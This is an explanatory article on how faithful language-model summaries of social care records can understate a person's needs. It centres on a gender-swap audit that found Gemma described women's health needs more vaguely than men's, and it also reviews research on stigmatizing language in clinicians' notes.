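# Detecting understated need in accurate language model summaries

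## What does it mean for an accurate summary to understate a need?

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Most current summarisers are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text in response to an instruction. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports that health and care services in the UK and US already use them to condense case notes and transcripts of visits. In November 2026 the UK government announced guidance for wider use of AI in social care (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026). Staff who decide how urgent a case is, and how much care to offer, may form their first view of a person from such a summary, so a summary that makes the person's need sound milder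 can leave them without a service.

An accurate summary understates a need when it leaves its reader thinking that a person is coping better than the record shows. This can happen even when the summary is entirely faithful, meaning that every statement in it has support in the source text. Evaluators check faithfulness because the usual worry about these summaries is that they contain errors.

An accurate summary can understate a need because the writer must choose which facts to keep and how to word them, and the source text doesn't determine either choice. In a 2024 JAMA viewpoint, reported by Healthcare Innovation in *Researchers* (2024), Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that there is no single correct way to select or order the data in a clinical summary, and that differences in length, organisation and tone could all influence how a clinician interprets the case.

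### One record, two true summaries

Suppose a care record contains the following (the example is invented):

> In the past month the person fell twice and broke a wrist. Hospital staff treated them for delirium, a sudden state of confusion. They now cannot bathe or dress without help.

Summary A reads: "The person fell twice in the past month, broke a wrist and had treatment for delirium. They cannot bathe or dress without help."

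Summary B reads: "The person has support needs with personal care following recent health complications."

A reviewer looking for mistakes would find none in either summary. Summary A nearly copies the record, so it is clearly accurate. Summary B is less literal, but the record supports it. Bathing and dressing are personal care, and someone who cannot do them without help has support needs. A fracture and delirium are both health complications, a month ago is recent, and the word "now" in the record supports "following".

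Everybody who fits Summary A also fits Summary B, but plenty of people fit Summary B without fitting Summary A. For example, Summary B is just as true of someone who had a chest infection and would like help getting out of the bath. A reader who has only Summary B must guess how great the person's needs are, and will probably guess towards the mild end, since people who know of something serious usually mention it.

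The pair is invented but plausible. In Rickman's audit of English care records, one model's summary of a man's notes listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. Its summary of the same notes with the gender changed used the phrase "subsequent health complications" instead.

### Four ways for a summary to depart from its source

Evaluators need to keep apart four changes that all affect how ill or dependent a person sounds.

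| Change | Invented summary text | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The person fell once and dresses without help." | No |
| Omission | "The person fell twice and broke a wrist." | Yes, but the delirium and the need for help are missing |
| Vaguer or milder wording | "The person had health complications and benefits from help with bathing and dressing." | Yes, in weaker terms |
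| Change of point of view | "The text describes the person's recent hospital treatment and care needs." | Yes, but the sentence is now about a document |

A summary's false statements can be additions to the source as well as contradictions of it. In an example from the JAMA viewpoint, a radiography report mentions chills and a cough, and the summary adds "fever", which completes a familiar set of symptoms and could change the diagnosis. Faithfulness checks are meant to catch such errors.

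Omission is harder to define, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) define it for clinical notes as information established in the consultation but missing from the note. They cite three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave facts out, so somebody has to decide which facts matter. When two leading language models graded the importance of the same details without written guidance, they agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of details.

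The line between an omission and a vaguer wording is blurred. An error scheme in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts "antibiotic given" as an omission when the source has a named drug with its dose and frequency. On that view Summary B omits the delirium, even though "health complications" covers it. Fox and colleagues treat the matter as one of degree, and grade each omission by how much of the missing fact survives elsewhere in the note. A workable rule is to ask whether a reader could recover the fact from the summary alone. Nobody could get from "health complications" back to delirium, so the fact is gone. "A period of confusion" keeps most of it in softer words. (Completeness scoring, which measures the share of important facts that a reader can recover, rests on the same question.)

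A summary can also be mild without being vague. "Benefits from help with bathing and dressing" names the tasks as specifically as the record does, but it omits the record's "cannot".

A change in point of view can understate a need while keeping even more of the content. If a summary opens with "The text describes", the subject of the sentence is the document, and the person's falls and confusion become topics it covers. The reader learns that the file mentions care needs but may not learn how serious they are.

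### Severity shift and framing shift

Two terms describe the effect of these changes on the reader. A **severity shift** makes a need or condition sound more or less serious in the summary than in the source. A **framing shift** changes the emphasis, tone or point of view but leaves the stated facts true.

Summary B contains a large severity shift because it replaces a fracture and delirium with "complications" and "cannot" with "support needs". The sentence "With help, the person can bathe and dress" shows a framing shift with little else mixed in. In ordinary use, it conveys the same fact as "cannot bathe or dress without help", but it starts with what the person can do.

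The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Leaving the delirium out of Summary A makes the person sound less ill without changing the tone of the rest. Putting "The text describes a person who" before a full list of the problems changes the point of view but keeps nearly all of the severity. A summary can also increase the severity, for example by calling the broken wrist "devastating injuries".

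Language models often seem to change the tone of a text when they summarise it, even when nobody asks them to. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a model label source texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and found that the label changed in about 22% of cases. In news interviews the changes went in both directions, with between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries going from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and between 7.3% and 8.6% going from neutral to negative. The study tested small or now outdated models on interviews and product reviews, and sentiment is only a rough measure of severity, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a current model that summarises care records.

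Newer models also change their wording while keeping the facts, at least when given a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations a set of invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. Every model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a product. The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it changed their order and, above all, their framing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts did not change, while the framing score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose by 0.196 towards the institution's goal. An example of such framing is describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", which keeps the figure but makes it sound small. A care summariser would not normally have a sales target, so the experiment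 cannot show how often care summaries understate needs. It does show that wording can change while the selection of facts stays the same, and that a check that only counted facts would have missed most of the change.

### When one group gets the milder version

A summariser can understate need without treating groups differently. One that turns everybody's delirium into "health complications" is a poor summariser and can do real damage, because people who only just qualify for care may appear not to. But staff who know it does this to everyone can allow for it.

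Suppose two records are identical except that one is about Mr Hall and the other is about Mrs Hall. The summariser produces Summary A for him and Summary B for her. Staff who read both summaries would reasonably see Mr Hall first. Knowing that the software tends to understate need would not help them unless they also knew whose need it understates.

Such a difference can take two forms. **Inclusion bias** means keeping or dropping different facts for different groups, as when Mr Hall's summary includes the delirium and Mrs Hall's omits it. **Linguistic bias** means wording the same facts differently for different groups, as when he "cannot bathe or dress without help" and she "benefits from help with bathing and dressing".

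The term inclusion bias comes from *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023), where it applied to people in news stories. Steen and Markert required that a person in the source be equally likely to appear in the summary whichever group they seem to belong to. Rickman applied the idea to topics in care notes. Steen and Markert's score compares odds, and the same arithmetic works for a single fact. Suppose a model keeps the delirium in 90 of 100 summaries about men and 80 of 100 about women. The odds are 90/10 = 9 for men and 80/20 = 4 for women, the ratio is 2.25, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1.25. A model without inclusion bias would score 0.

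Omission and vague wording are hard to separate here too. Rickman classifies the "health complications" pair as inclusion bias because the diagnoses are missing. Someone else might call it linguistic bias because both summaries mention the illness. Evaluators should choose a rule for such cases before counting them; otherwise, the same summaries will support different conclusions about which bias a model has.

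Whichever form it takes, a group difference cannot show up in a single summary. A reader who compares Summary B with its source can see that it understates the need, but cannot tell whether the model would have written the same about a man. This follows from how the field defines bias. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines group fairness as requiring some measured outcome *M* to be nearly equal for groups *G* and *G′*, so that |*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G′*)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest gap that the evaluator will tolerate. A single summary provides a measurement for only one group, so the gap cannot be calculated.

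Comparing a set of men's summaries with a set of women's is not enough either, because the records behind them differ. Steen and Markert showed how misleading this can be. In two standard collections of news articles, stories with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family. They then simulated crude summarisers, including one that kept more sentences from sports stories and fewer from family stories, without regard to gender. Another was designed to favour sentences with male words in sports stories and female words in family stories. On one collection, the gender-blind program scored 0.14 for bias and the one designed to be sexist scored 0.10, even after a correction for how often each gender appeared in the sources.

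Evaluators can avoid this problem by holding the record fixed and changing only the person's apparent group. Two versions of a source text that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, title or pronoun, form a swap pair. Mr and Mrs Hall's records are an example. One pair is weak evidence because a model can produce two different summaries of the same text, so evaluators need many pairs.

### Unfair description and unequal services

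Researchers commonly divide the harm from biased systems into two types. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces this division to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. **Representational harm** occurs when a system describes a group unfairly. **Allocational harm** occurs when members of a group receive less of something, such as money, jobs or care. Representational harm can be damaging in itself, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that it often leads to allocational harm.

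Understatement is an unusual representational harm because it need not sound hostile. Most of the examples Gallegos and colleagues give are slurs, stereotypes and similar language. A filter for offensive language would not flag Summary B, which might even read as the kinder of the two summaries. The closest entry in their list is probably erasure, in which a group's experiences are left out. If a model regularly calls women's illnesses "complications" but names men's illnesses, it misrepresents women's needs whether or not any particular woman loses a service.

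A rule for allocating care shows how this can lead to allocational harm. In England, *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015* set out when an adult's needs qualify. The needs must arise from an impairment or illness, leave the person unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, and be likely to have a significant effect on the person's well-being. The outcomes include maintaining personal hygiene and being appropriately clothed. Summary A contains evidence on both. Summary B has "personal care", which might refer to just one of them, and "support needs", which doesn't specify whether the person could manage alone.

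A council has to assess someone's needs before it applies this test, and a careful assessor visiting the person would find out about the bathing and dressing. Rickman expects such visits to soften a misleading first impression, but thinks it optimistic to assume that they remove it entirely. The summary may also affect how soon the visit happens. Tone matters as much as missing detail, because the regulations count people as unable to achieve an outcome if they cannot do so without assistance. "With help, the person can bathe and dress" sounds positive, but it describes someone who legally counts as unable to do either.

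## What did the gender-swap test on English care records find?

Rickman's audit is the main evidence that a summariser can understate one group's needs in real care records. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from Rickman's employer, the London School of Economics, it was the first study to measure gender bias in language model summaries of such records. In this swap test, models summarised both members of many swap pairs, and Rickman compared the results. Google's Gemma mentioned health problems less often in its summaries about women and described women's needs less directly. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, showed no significant gender difference on any measure.

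### How Rickman made the swap pairs

The records came from one London local authority, where social workers wrote them between 2010 and 2020. When social workers there assess someone's care needs, one question asks them for a "pen portrait" of the person. Rickman began with 3,046 older people who were receiving care and kept the portraits of at least 200 words, which left 2,030. Rickman then removed:

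- duplicates and near-duplicates
- portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts (a history of mastectomy, for example), because changing the pronouns would not produce a comparable case
- portraits of more than 500 words, because the graphics card available ran out of memory on them.

Llama 3 prepared the remaining texts in two steps. It was first meant to reproduce each portrait exactly, but in practice it corrected the spelling, punctuation and typing errors. It then rewrote the clean version with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman". Without the cleaning step, a swapped text might have differed from its original in spelling as well as gender.

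A program checked each pair by splitting both versions into sentences and counting the words, ignoring gendered ones such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded every pair whose counts didn't match. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people's average age was 82.5, and the records listed 69% of them as white British.

Four models summarised the texts. Two were from 2024, Gemma with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Rickman added two models from 2019 as benchmarks, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each model summarised each text at six length settings: limits of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and no limit.

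This makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's release and The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025) both report 29,616 pairs, twice the true number. Each model wrote 3,702 summaries about women and 3,702 about men.

### Sentiment scores

Rickman's first analysis used software that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. One tool, Regard, is designed to detect demographic bias and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. Another, SiEBERT, was trained on reviews and social media posts. It labels each sentence positive or negative, so a summary's average score is the share of its sentences labelled positive.

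Rickman first tried the tools on the input texts, since the male and female versions of the same text should get the same score. Regard and SiEBERT passed, with gaps of about 0.0006 that could easily be chance. A third tool, based on a model called DistilBERT, failed. It scored the male versions about 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the appendix to Rickman's working paper. It did so whether the social worker had originally written about a man or a woman, so Llama 3's rewriting can't explain the gap. Rickman dropped the tool. Even a gap this small matters, because it is as large as the one Regard later measured in Gemma's summaries.

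The gaps in the summaries were as follows. A positive number means that the summaries about women sounded more positive.

| Model | Regard (women minus men) | SiEBERT (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 (not significant) | −0.0055 (not significant) |
| BART | −0.0036 (not significant) | 0.0094 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.010 |

By SiEBERT's scoring, the share of positive sentences was 4.2 percentage points higher in Gemma's summaries about women than in those about men, or about one extra positive sentence in every 24. To see how much this depended on a few unusual notes, Rickman repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the notes. The SiEBERT gap for Gemma was significant at the 1% level every time, and the Regard gap was significant at the 5% level 962 times. The BART and T5 gaps reached the 5% level in between 331 and 651 of the samples.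 Llama 3's two gaps reached it in 32 and 40 samples, slightly fewer than the 50 or so expected by chance alone.

So Gemma's gap doesn't depend on a handful of notes, but it's much less clear what the gap measures. The correlation between Regard and SiEBERT scores was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Compared with summaries limited to 50 tokens, those with no limit scored 0.045 higher on Regard but 0.084 lower on SiEBERT, and both differences are larger than Gemma's gender gap on the same tool.

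Part of the SiEBERT result may also come from how the tool handles neutral sentences, since it has to label every sentence positive or negative. It might well label "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" positive because the sentence contains nothing bad, and the word counts show that Gemma wrote many more sentences like that about women. In that case, the sentiment gap and the word counts would partly measure the same difference in phrasing. Rickman treats the sentiment scores as a sign that some difference exists and relies on the words to show what it is.

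### Words about health

For the second analysis, Rickman used Llama 3 and Gemma to find terms related to four themes in the original notes, edited the lists by hand and counted the terms in the summaries. The listed terms appeared equally often in the male and female inputs, so any difference in the summaries should come from the summariser.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
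|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more words about physical health, 8.1% more about mental health and 9.9% more about appearance for men than for women. All three differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but none of Llama 3's differences did.

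These gaps are small enough that someone reading a single summary would be unlikely to notice them. Averaged over 3,702 summaries, the physical health gap is one missing word in every five or six summaries about women, and the mental health gap is one in every 14. But the missing words may not be spread evenly. In the pair where Gemma replaced delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 with "health complications", the woman's summary lost three diagnoses at once.

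The counting method is crude, and its errors could make the measured gap too large or too small. The program matched any word that begins with a listed term, so "uti", for urinary tract infection, also matches "utilise", and "pain" matches "painting". The physical health list includes the phrase "care needs", so a general mention of a woman's care needs may count as information about her health. If so, the gap in specific health information is probably larger than 4.7%.

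The equal totals for subjective language are also misleading, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The list of subjective words includes "needs", which Gemma used more for women, and "unable" and "happy", which it used more for men.

The significance tests for themes also understate the uncertainty. They treat every word as independent evidence, but Gemma summarised each note six times, so a quirk in how it handled one note could appear in all six summaries.

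### Individual words

The third analysis compared the frequency of every dictionary word. Rickman counted a word as different only if it passed two tests, one on the overall totals and one that compared the two versions of each note. On this standard, 34 words differed for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. Some of Gemma's were:

| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
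|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| ability | 445 | 306 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| happy | 272 | 387 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" shows by far the biggest difference. Gemma tended to begin a summary about a woman with a sentence like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and one about a man with a sentence like "Mr Smith has care needs". This shift in framing also accounts for "describe" and several other words on Rickman's list, such as "highlight", "mention" and "discuss".

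Rickman gives examples of what the differences looked like in pairs made from the same note:

| Summary about a man | Summary about a woman |
|---|---|
| With dementia, he is "unable to meet his needs at home" | With dementia, she "requires assistance with daily living activities" |
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." |
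| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | A sentence that begins "The text describes" and refers to her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

The dementia pair shows linguistic bias, because both versions include the diagnosis and the need for help, but only the man's describes him as unable to cope at home. In the other two pairs, the woman's sentence also leaves out facts that are in the man's. A manager choosing between the people in the middle row would almost certainly send someone to see the man first.

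Rickman chose these examples, so they don't show how often Gemma did this. They are also extracts, so the woman's summary in the last row may have mentioned her neck in the next sentence. If it did, the opening is clumsy but fairly harmless.

Both LSE's release and the newspaper report list "disabled" first among the words that Gemma used more for men. It is probably the weakest evidence of the words in the table. Gemma used it 18 times in 3,702 summaries, which is less than half a percent, and because Gemma summarised every note six times, three notes could account for all 18 uses. BART showed the opposite pattern, using the word 18 times for women and never for men. The results for "unable" and "complex" are based on many more summaries.

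The older models' summaries for men and women differed mostly in which facts they included. In one pair, BART added a sentence to the woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". Overall, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which is not a significant difference. Rickman argues that the difference could matter anyway, since a single sentence like that may change how a social worker treats the person it describes. This seems right, and it applies to Gemma too, because a test on averages can miss a rare sentence that does a lot of harm.

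### Did Gemma omit women's illnesses or invent men's?

If a man's summary mentions delirium and the matching woman's summary doesn't, Gemma may have left it out of the woman's summary or made it up for the man's. Making it up would be an ordinary accuracy failure, and the woman's needs would not have been understated.

Rickman checked this by searching every note and every summary for 54 medical terms. A term that appeared in a summary but not in its note counted as invented. Across all four models, this happened 18 times in 1,599,264 checks (54 terms × 29,616 summaries), 11 times for women and seven times for men.

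The figure of 1.6 million makes the models look better than they should, because most of the 54 conditions were irrelevant to most of the notes. A fairer measure is eighteen inventions in 29,616 summaries, or about one in 1,600, which is still very few. Gemma used 946 more physical and mental health words for men than for women, and seven invented diagnoses would explain almost none of that difference even if Gemma had produced all seven. Rickman therefore concludes that the difference comes mainly from omissions in the summaries about women.

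This is convincing for diagnoses, but the check covered only medical terms, so it can't show whether the notes supported words like "independent" or "complex". It would also miss a real diagnosis attributed to the wrong person, such as a husband's dementia.

### Llama 3 and the synthetic notes

Llama 3's results are a useful control because it summarised the same notes and Rickman applied the same tools and tests to its output. If the method itself created gender gaps, they should have appeared for Llama 3 too. Its physical health counts for women and men were within 0.6% of each other, and slightly higher for women.

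It is harder to tell whether Llama 3 is free of this bias, because it also cleaned and gender-swapped the texts before summarising them. The main problem is the filter on mismatched pairs. If Llama 3 changed more than the gender when it rewrote a note, the word counts would often differ, and Rickman would have discarded the pair. Those may be the notes where a person's gender affects how Llama 3 writes, so removing them could make the model look less biased than it is. Rickman doesn't discuss this possibility. An evaluator could test it by using a different program to swap the genders.

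The objection is much weaker for the Gemma result. Gemma received both versions of each note after Llama 3 had processed them, and Regard and SiEBERT showed no difference between the versions. It's hard to see how Llama 3's processing could have made Gemma write "The text describes" nearly twice as often for women.

Confidentiality rules prevent Rickman from sharing the real notes, so *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc* (Rickman, 2024) contains the audit code and around 400 synthetic case notes written by language models. On these synthetic notes, Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men, and used "text", "describe" and "emphasise" more for women. Llama 3 again showed no significant differences.

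The Gemma result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one set of records, but this is only a partial replication because the same researcher applied the same method to the same models. Rickman notes that Shan and colleagues also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, while Zhang and colleagues found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

### Did Gemma understate women's needs?

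Rickman concludes that Gemma downplayed women's needs more often than men's. Some of the word counts fit this conclusion well. Gemma used fewer health terms for women, called their medical histories "complex" less often and was more likely to describe them as managing "despite" their problems.

Other word counts fit less well with the idea that Gemma understated women's needs. Gemma used "unable" 35% more for men, but also "able" 23% more. For each use of "able" there were 0.40 uses of "unable" in the summaries about women and 0.44 in those about men, so the balance between the two words differed only slightly. "Happy" was 42% more common for men, mostly in statements that they were happy with their care. "Needs" was 14% more common for women, which is the reverse of what one would expect from simple understatement.

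The counts for "require" fit Rickman's interpretation particularly poorly. Rickman treats "she requires assistance" as a typical euphemism for women, where a man would be described as "unable" to do something. Gemma used "require" 23% more for men, and on the synthetic notes, both "require" and "assistance" were more common for men. The dementia pair quoted above is a real example, but it doesn't reflect a general tendency to use "requires assistance" for women.

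Gemma was more direct about men, which explains nearly all of these counts. It more often said what a man could do, couldn't do, required, received or was happy about. With women, it more often wrote about the document, or referred to their "needs" and "ability" as topics. In a plain-language summary of the study, Rickman similarly writes that Gemma downplayed women's needs or described them "more vaguely".

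Vague wording can still understate need, because readers tend to assume the milder meaning and everyone in the audit was already receiving care, many of them with serious conditions. Rickman's conclusion about Gemma therefore seems broadly right, although the average effect is small and comes more from indirect writing than from consistently more positive descriptions of women. The writing about women is not always less direct, either. In one pair, the man is described as "a disabled individual" and the woman, more informatively, as "a wheelchair user".

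The audit also compared summaries with each other without scoring how serious each one sounded relative to its source. For example, the man's summary mentioned a "complex medical history" and the woman's did not. If the social worker had described the history as complex, the woman's summary played it down. If the social worker had only listed three conditions, Gemma added "complex" itself, and the man's summary played it up. The gap between the two people is the same in both cases, and so is the risk that he gets help before she does. But to find out whether Gemma understates need, an evaluator has to check the summaries against the notes, which Rickman did for diagnoses but not for the rest of the wording.

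### Short notes, old models and no care decisions

The notes in the audit were between 200 and 500 words long, whereas a full care record can cover decades. Rickman explains that information governance rules kept the real records off larger cloud machines, and that long texts are more likely to contain details that no longer make sense after a gender swap. Rickman also sees no compelling reason to think the length of the input would change the gendered language.

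This answer is reasonable for wording but weaker for omission. A model can keep nearly everything when it summarises a 300-word note with no length limit, but it must drop nearly everything when it summarises 20 years of notes, which gives it far more chances to drop different things for women and men. The gap in practice could be larger or smaller than the one Rickman measured.

Rickman has a better answer to the worry about random variation. Each model summarised every note at six lengths, the Gemma gap appeared on several measures, and Rickman reports that the general pattern holds if any single word is removed. However, the models ran on default settings, which produce a different summary of the same text each time, and Rickman did not summarise unchanged notes twice to measure how much the summaries vary by chance.

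The age of the models is a more serious limit on what the audit shows about current practice. In a response reported by The Guardian in August 2025, Google pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma. The model was by then in its third generation, which Google expected to perform better, and the company said it had never recommended Gemma for medical use. The article's headline refers to AI tools "used by English councils". LSE says that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but nobody has shown that any of them used Gemma. Rickman told the newspaper that "we don't actually know which models are being used at the moment".

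Rickman's case for testing applies even to councils that don't use Gemma. Gemma and Llama 3 were similar in size and came out in the same year, but Gemma had a clear gender gap and Rickman detected none in Llama 3. A council therefore can't infer from a model's age or size that it treats women and men alike, and would have to test the model it plans to buy.

No social worker or manager read the summaries, so the audit did not measure any effect on care. In the working paper, Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who don't yet know the case, such as a manager deciding which cases to allocate. Gemma described the man in one pair as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as "living alone in a town house", and a manager might well react differently to the two. It is less clear that the average gap, about one physical health word in every five or six summaries, would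 change many decisions. A researcher could test this by giving each manager one summary from a pair and asking how soon the person should get a visit.

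## What do studies of clinicians' notes show about wording?

The closest evidence on whether a milder summary would change a patient's care comes from research on notes that doctors and nurses wrote. Most of this research is about stigmatizing language, meaning wording that blames, doubts or stereotypes the patient. It shows that wording can affect treatment, and it has produced lists of words that an evaluator can count in a summary. But the lists are a poor tool for finding understated need, because researchers built them to find stigmatizing language.

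### Does wording change treatment?

In an experiment published in 2018, Goddu and colleagues asked 413 medical students and trainee doctors at a US teaching hospital to read a note about an invented patient. He is a 28-year-old man who has come to the emergency department with an attack of severe pain caused by sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Survey software randomly gave each reader either a neutral note or a stigmatizing one with the same medical information. In the neutral note, he "still has 10/10 pain" and is not tolerating his oxygen mask. In the stigmatizing note, he insists that his pain is "still a 10" and refuses the mask.

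On a scale of attitudes towards the patient that runs from 7 to 35, readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1 and readers of the stigmatizing note averaged 20.3. The trainee doctors also chose his pain relief, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. The averages were 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatizing one. (These figures are from Goddu and colleagues' *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019); the original abstract has different ones.)

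A gap of 0.6 would result if six in ten doctors chose treatment one step weaker. That is a large effect for a change in wording, but the two notes differed in about 20 places, and the experiment can't show which differences mattered. Some were differences in content. For example, only the stigmatizing note mentions that the man had been with friends outside a McDonald's. There is some evidence that much smaller changes matter too. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) cites experiments in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for a "substance abuser" than for someone with a "substance use disorder".

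Among Goddu's readers, 55% of those who read the stigmatizing note judged that its writer had a negative attitude to the patient, compared with 12% of those who read the neutral one. Readers who notice hostility can try to discount it, but Summary B's vague "health complications" gives its readers no such warning. Goddu's result is therefore good evidence that wording can change care, but only indirect evidence about summaries that are too mild.

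### Whose notes contain these words?

In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched notes from a Chicago hospital for 15 descriptors, including "aggressive", "refuse" and "(non-)compliant". A plain word search would count "has been compliant" and "using a non-compliant balloon" as criticisms of the patient, so the researchers labelled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a program to separate negative uses from positive and irrelevant ones.

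Himmelstein and colleagues took a longer list of terms from guidelines on language about diabetes, drug use and pain. They report stigmatizing language in 1,197 admission notes, or 2.5% of their sample. Their list includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times, presumably often in diagnoses such as heart failure. If all those uses were in the 1,197 notes, each note would contain about 22 on average, so the authors probably used a stricter rule than matching terms on the list to get the 2.5%.

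The rules used to identify stigmatizing language greatly affect how much is found. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. An evaluator who finds such language in 5% of a model's summaries can't tell from published rates whether that is high or low. The count is only useful for comparing texts that the same program has searched in the same way.

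*Testimonial Injustice* (2021), by Beach and colleagues, concentrates on disbelief. The researchers read 600 clinic notes and identified three signs of it:

- quotation marks, as in a patient who had a "reaction" to a drug
- judgement words, such as "claims" and "insists"
- evidentials, which are sentences that report a patient's symptoms or experience as hearsay.

*Beyond Words*, a guide to teaching medical students about language, uses two phrases from Goddu's notes to show the effect of an evidential. A reader would assume that a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" is in severe pain, but might doubt it if the the note says he comes in "stating he has 10/10 pain".

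All three features can appear without expressing doubt. A social worker may write "she reports two falls" only because nobody saw them. Saha, one of the researchers, grants this in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients*, but asks why harmless habits would differ by patients' race and gender. Even so, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) left quotation marks and evidentials out of a much larger study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, because they often express no doubt. They trained a program to judge the remaining words in context. The program counts "he insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". They also counted phrases that support a patient's credibility, such as "reliable historian" (a "historian" is a patient giving an account of their own illness).

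| Study | Notes | What the researchers counted | Notes about Black patients compared with notes about white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 | Negative descriptors | 2.54 times the odds |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 | Stigmatizing terms | 0.67 percentage points more notes |
| *Testimonial Injustice* | 9,251 | Quotation marks | 1.48 times the odds |
| *Testimonial Injustice* | 9,251 | Judgement words | 1.25 times the odds |
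| Beach and colleagues | 13,065,081 | Words that undermine credibility | 1.29 times the odds |
| Beach and colleagues | 13,065,081 | Words that support credibility | 0.82 times the odds |

The direction is consistent, but the patients have different illnesses, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference between them. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) found that patients with sickle cell disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with Black patients without it. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder, so some of the hostility may be a reaction to opioid use.

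The differences between women and men were much smaller. *Testimonial Injustice* found that notes about women had 1.22 times the odds of containing quotation marks, but did not differ from notes about men in judgement words or evidentials. Himmelstein and colleagues found no significant gender difference in their full sample. An evaluator relying on these lists would have had little reason to expect the gap Rickman found in Gemma's summaries.

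David Markowitz's analysis of 1.8 million medical records offers a closer parallel to Gemma. According to the University of Oregon's *Study finds bias in how doctors talk to Black, female patients*, doctors referred to women more impersonally than to men, which resembles Gemma's tendency to open women's summaries with "The text describes". Doctors also used fewer negative emotion words about Black patients than about white patients, which could mean that they expressed less hostility or that they recorded less of the patients' distress.

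### AI drafts and clinicians' edits

Some clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the versions that clinicians finalised. The notes came from a pilot of two commercial products at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025. At least one of the 251 stigmatising terms on the study's list appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections that had contained none, and removed every term from 2,371.

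The matched terms make it doubtful that the software writes more respectfully than clinicians do. "Control" and "believes" account for 52% of all matches in the drafts, and both are often harmless, as in "blood sugar control". The terms that clinicians added most often were "states" (1,176 times) and "apparently" (853 times). These look like evidentials, and some probably expressed doubt. Others may have corrected a draft that presented the patient's account as an established fact. The researchers had no recordings or transcripts to check against. They also left out 32,034 sections, about a third of the original data, because the final version was empty, so the comparison provides little evidence about drafts that clinicians threw away. They didn't compare groups of patients either.

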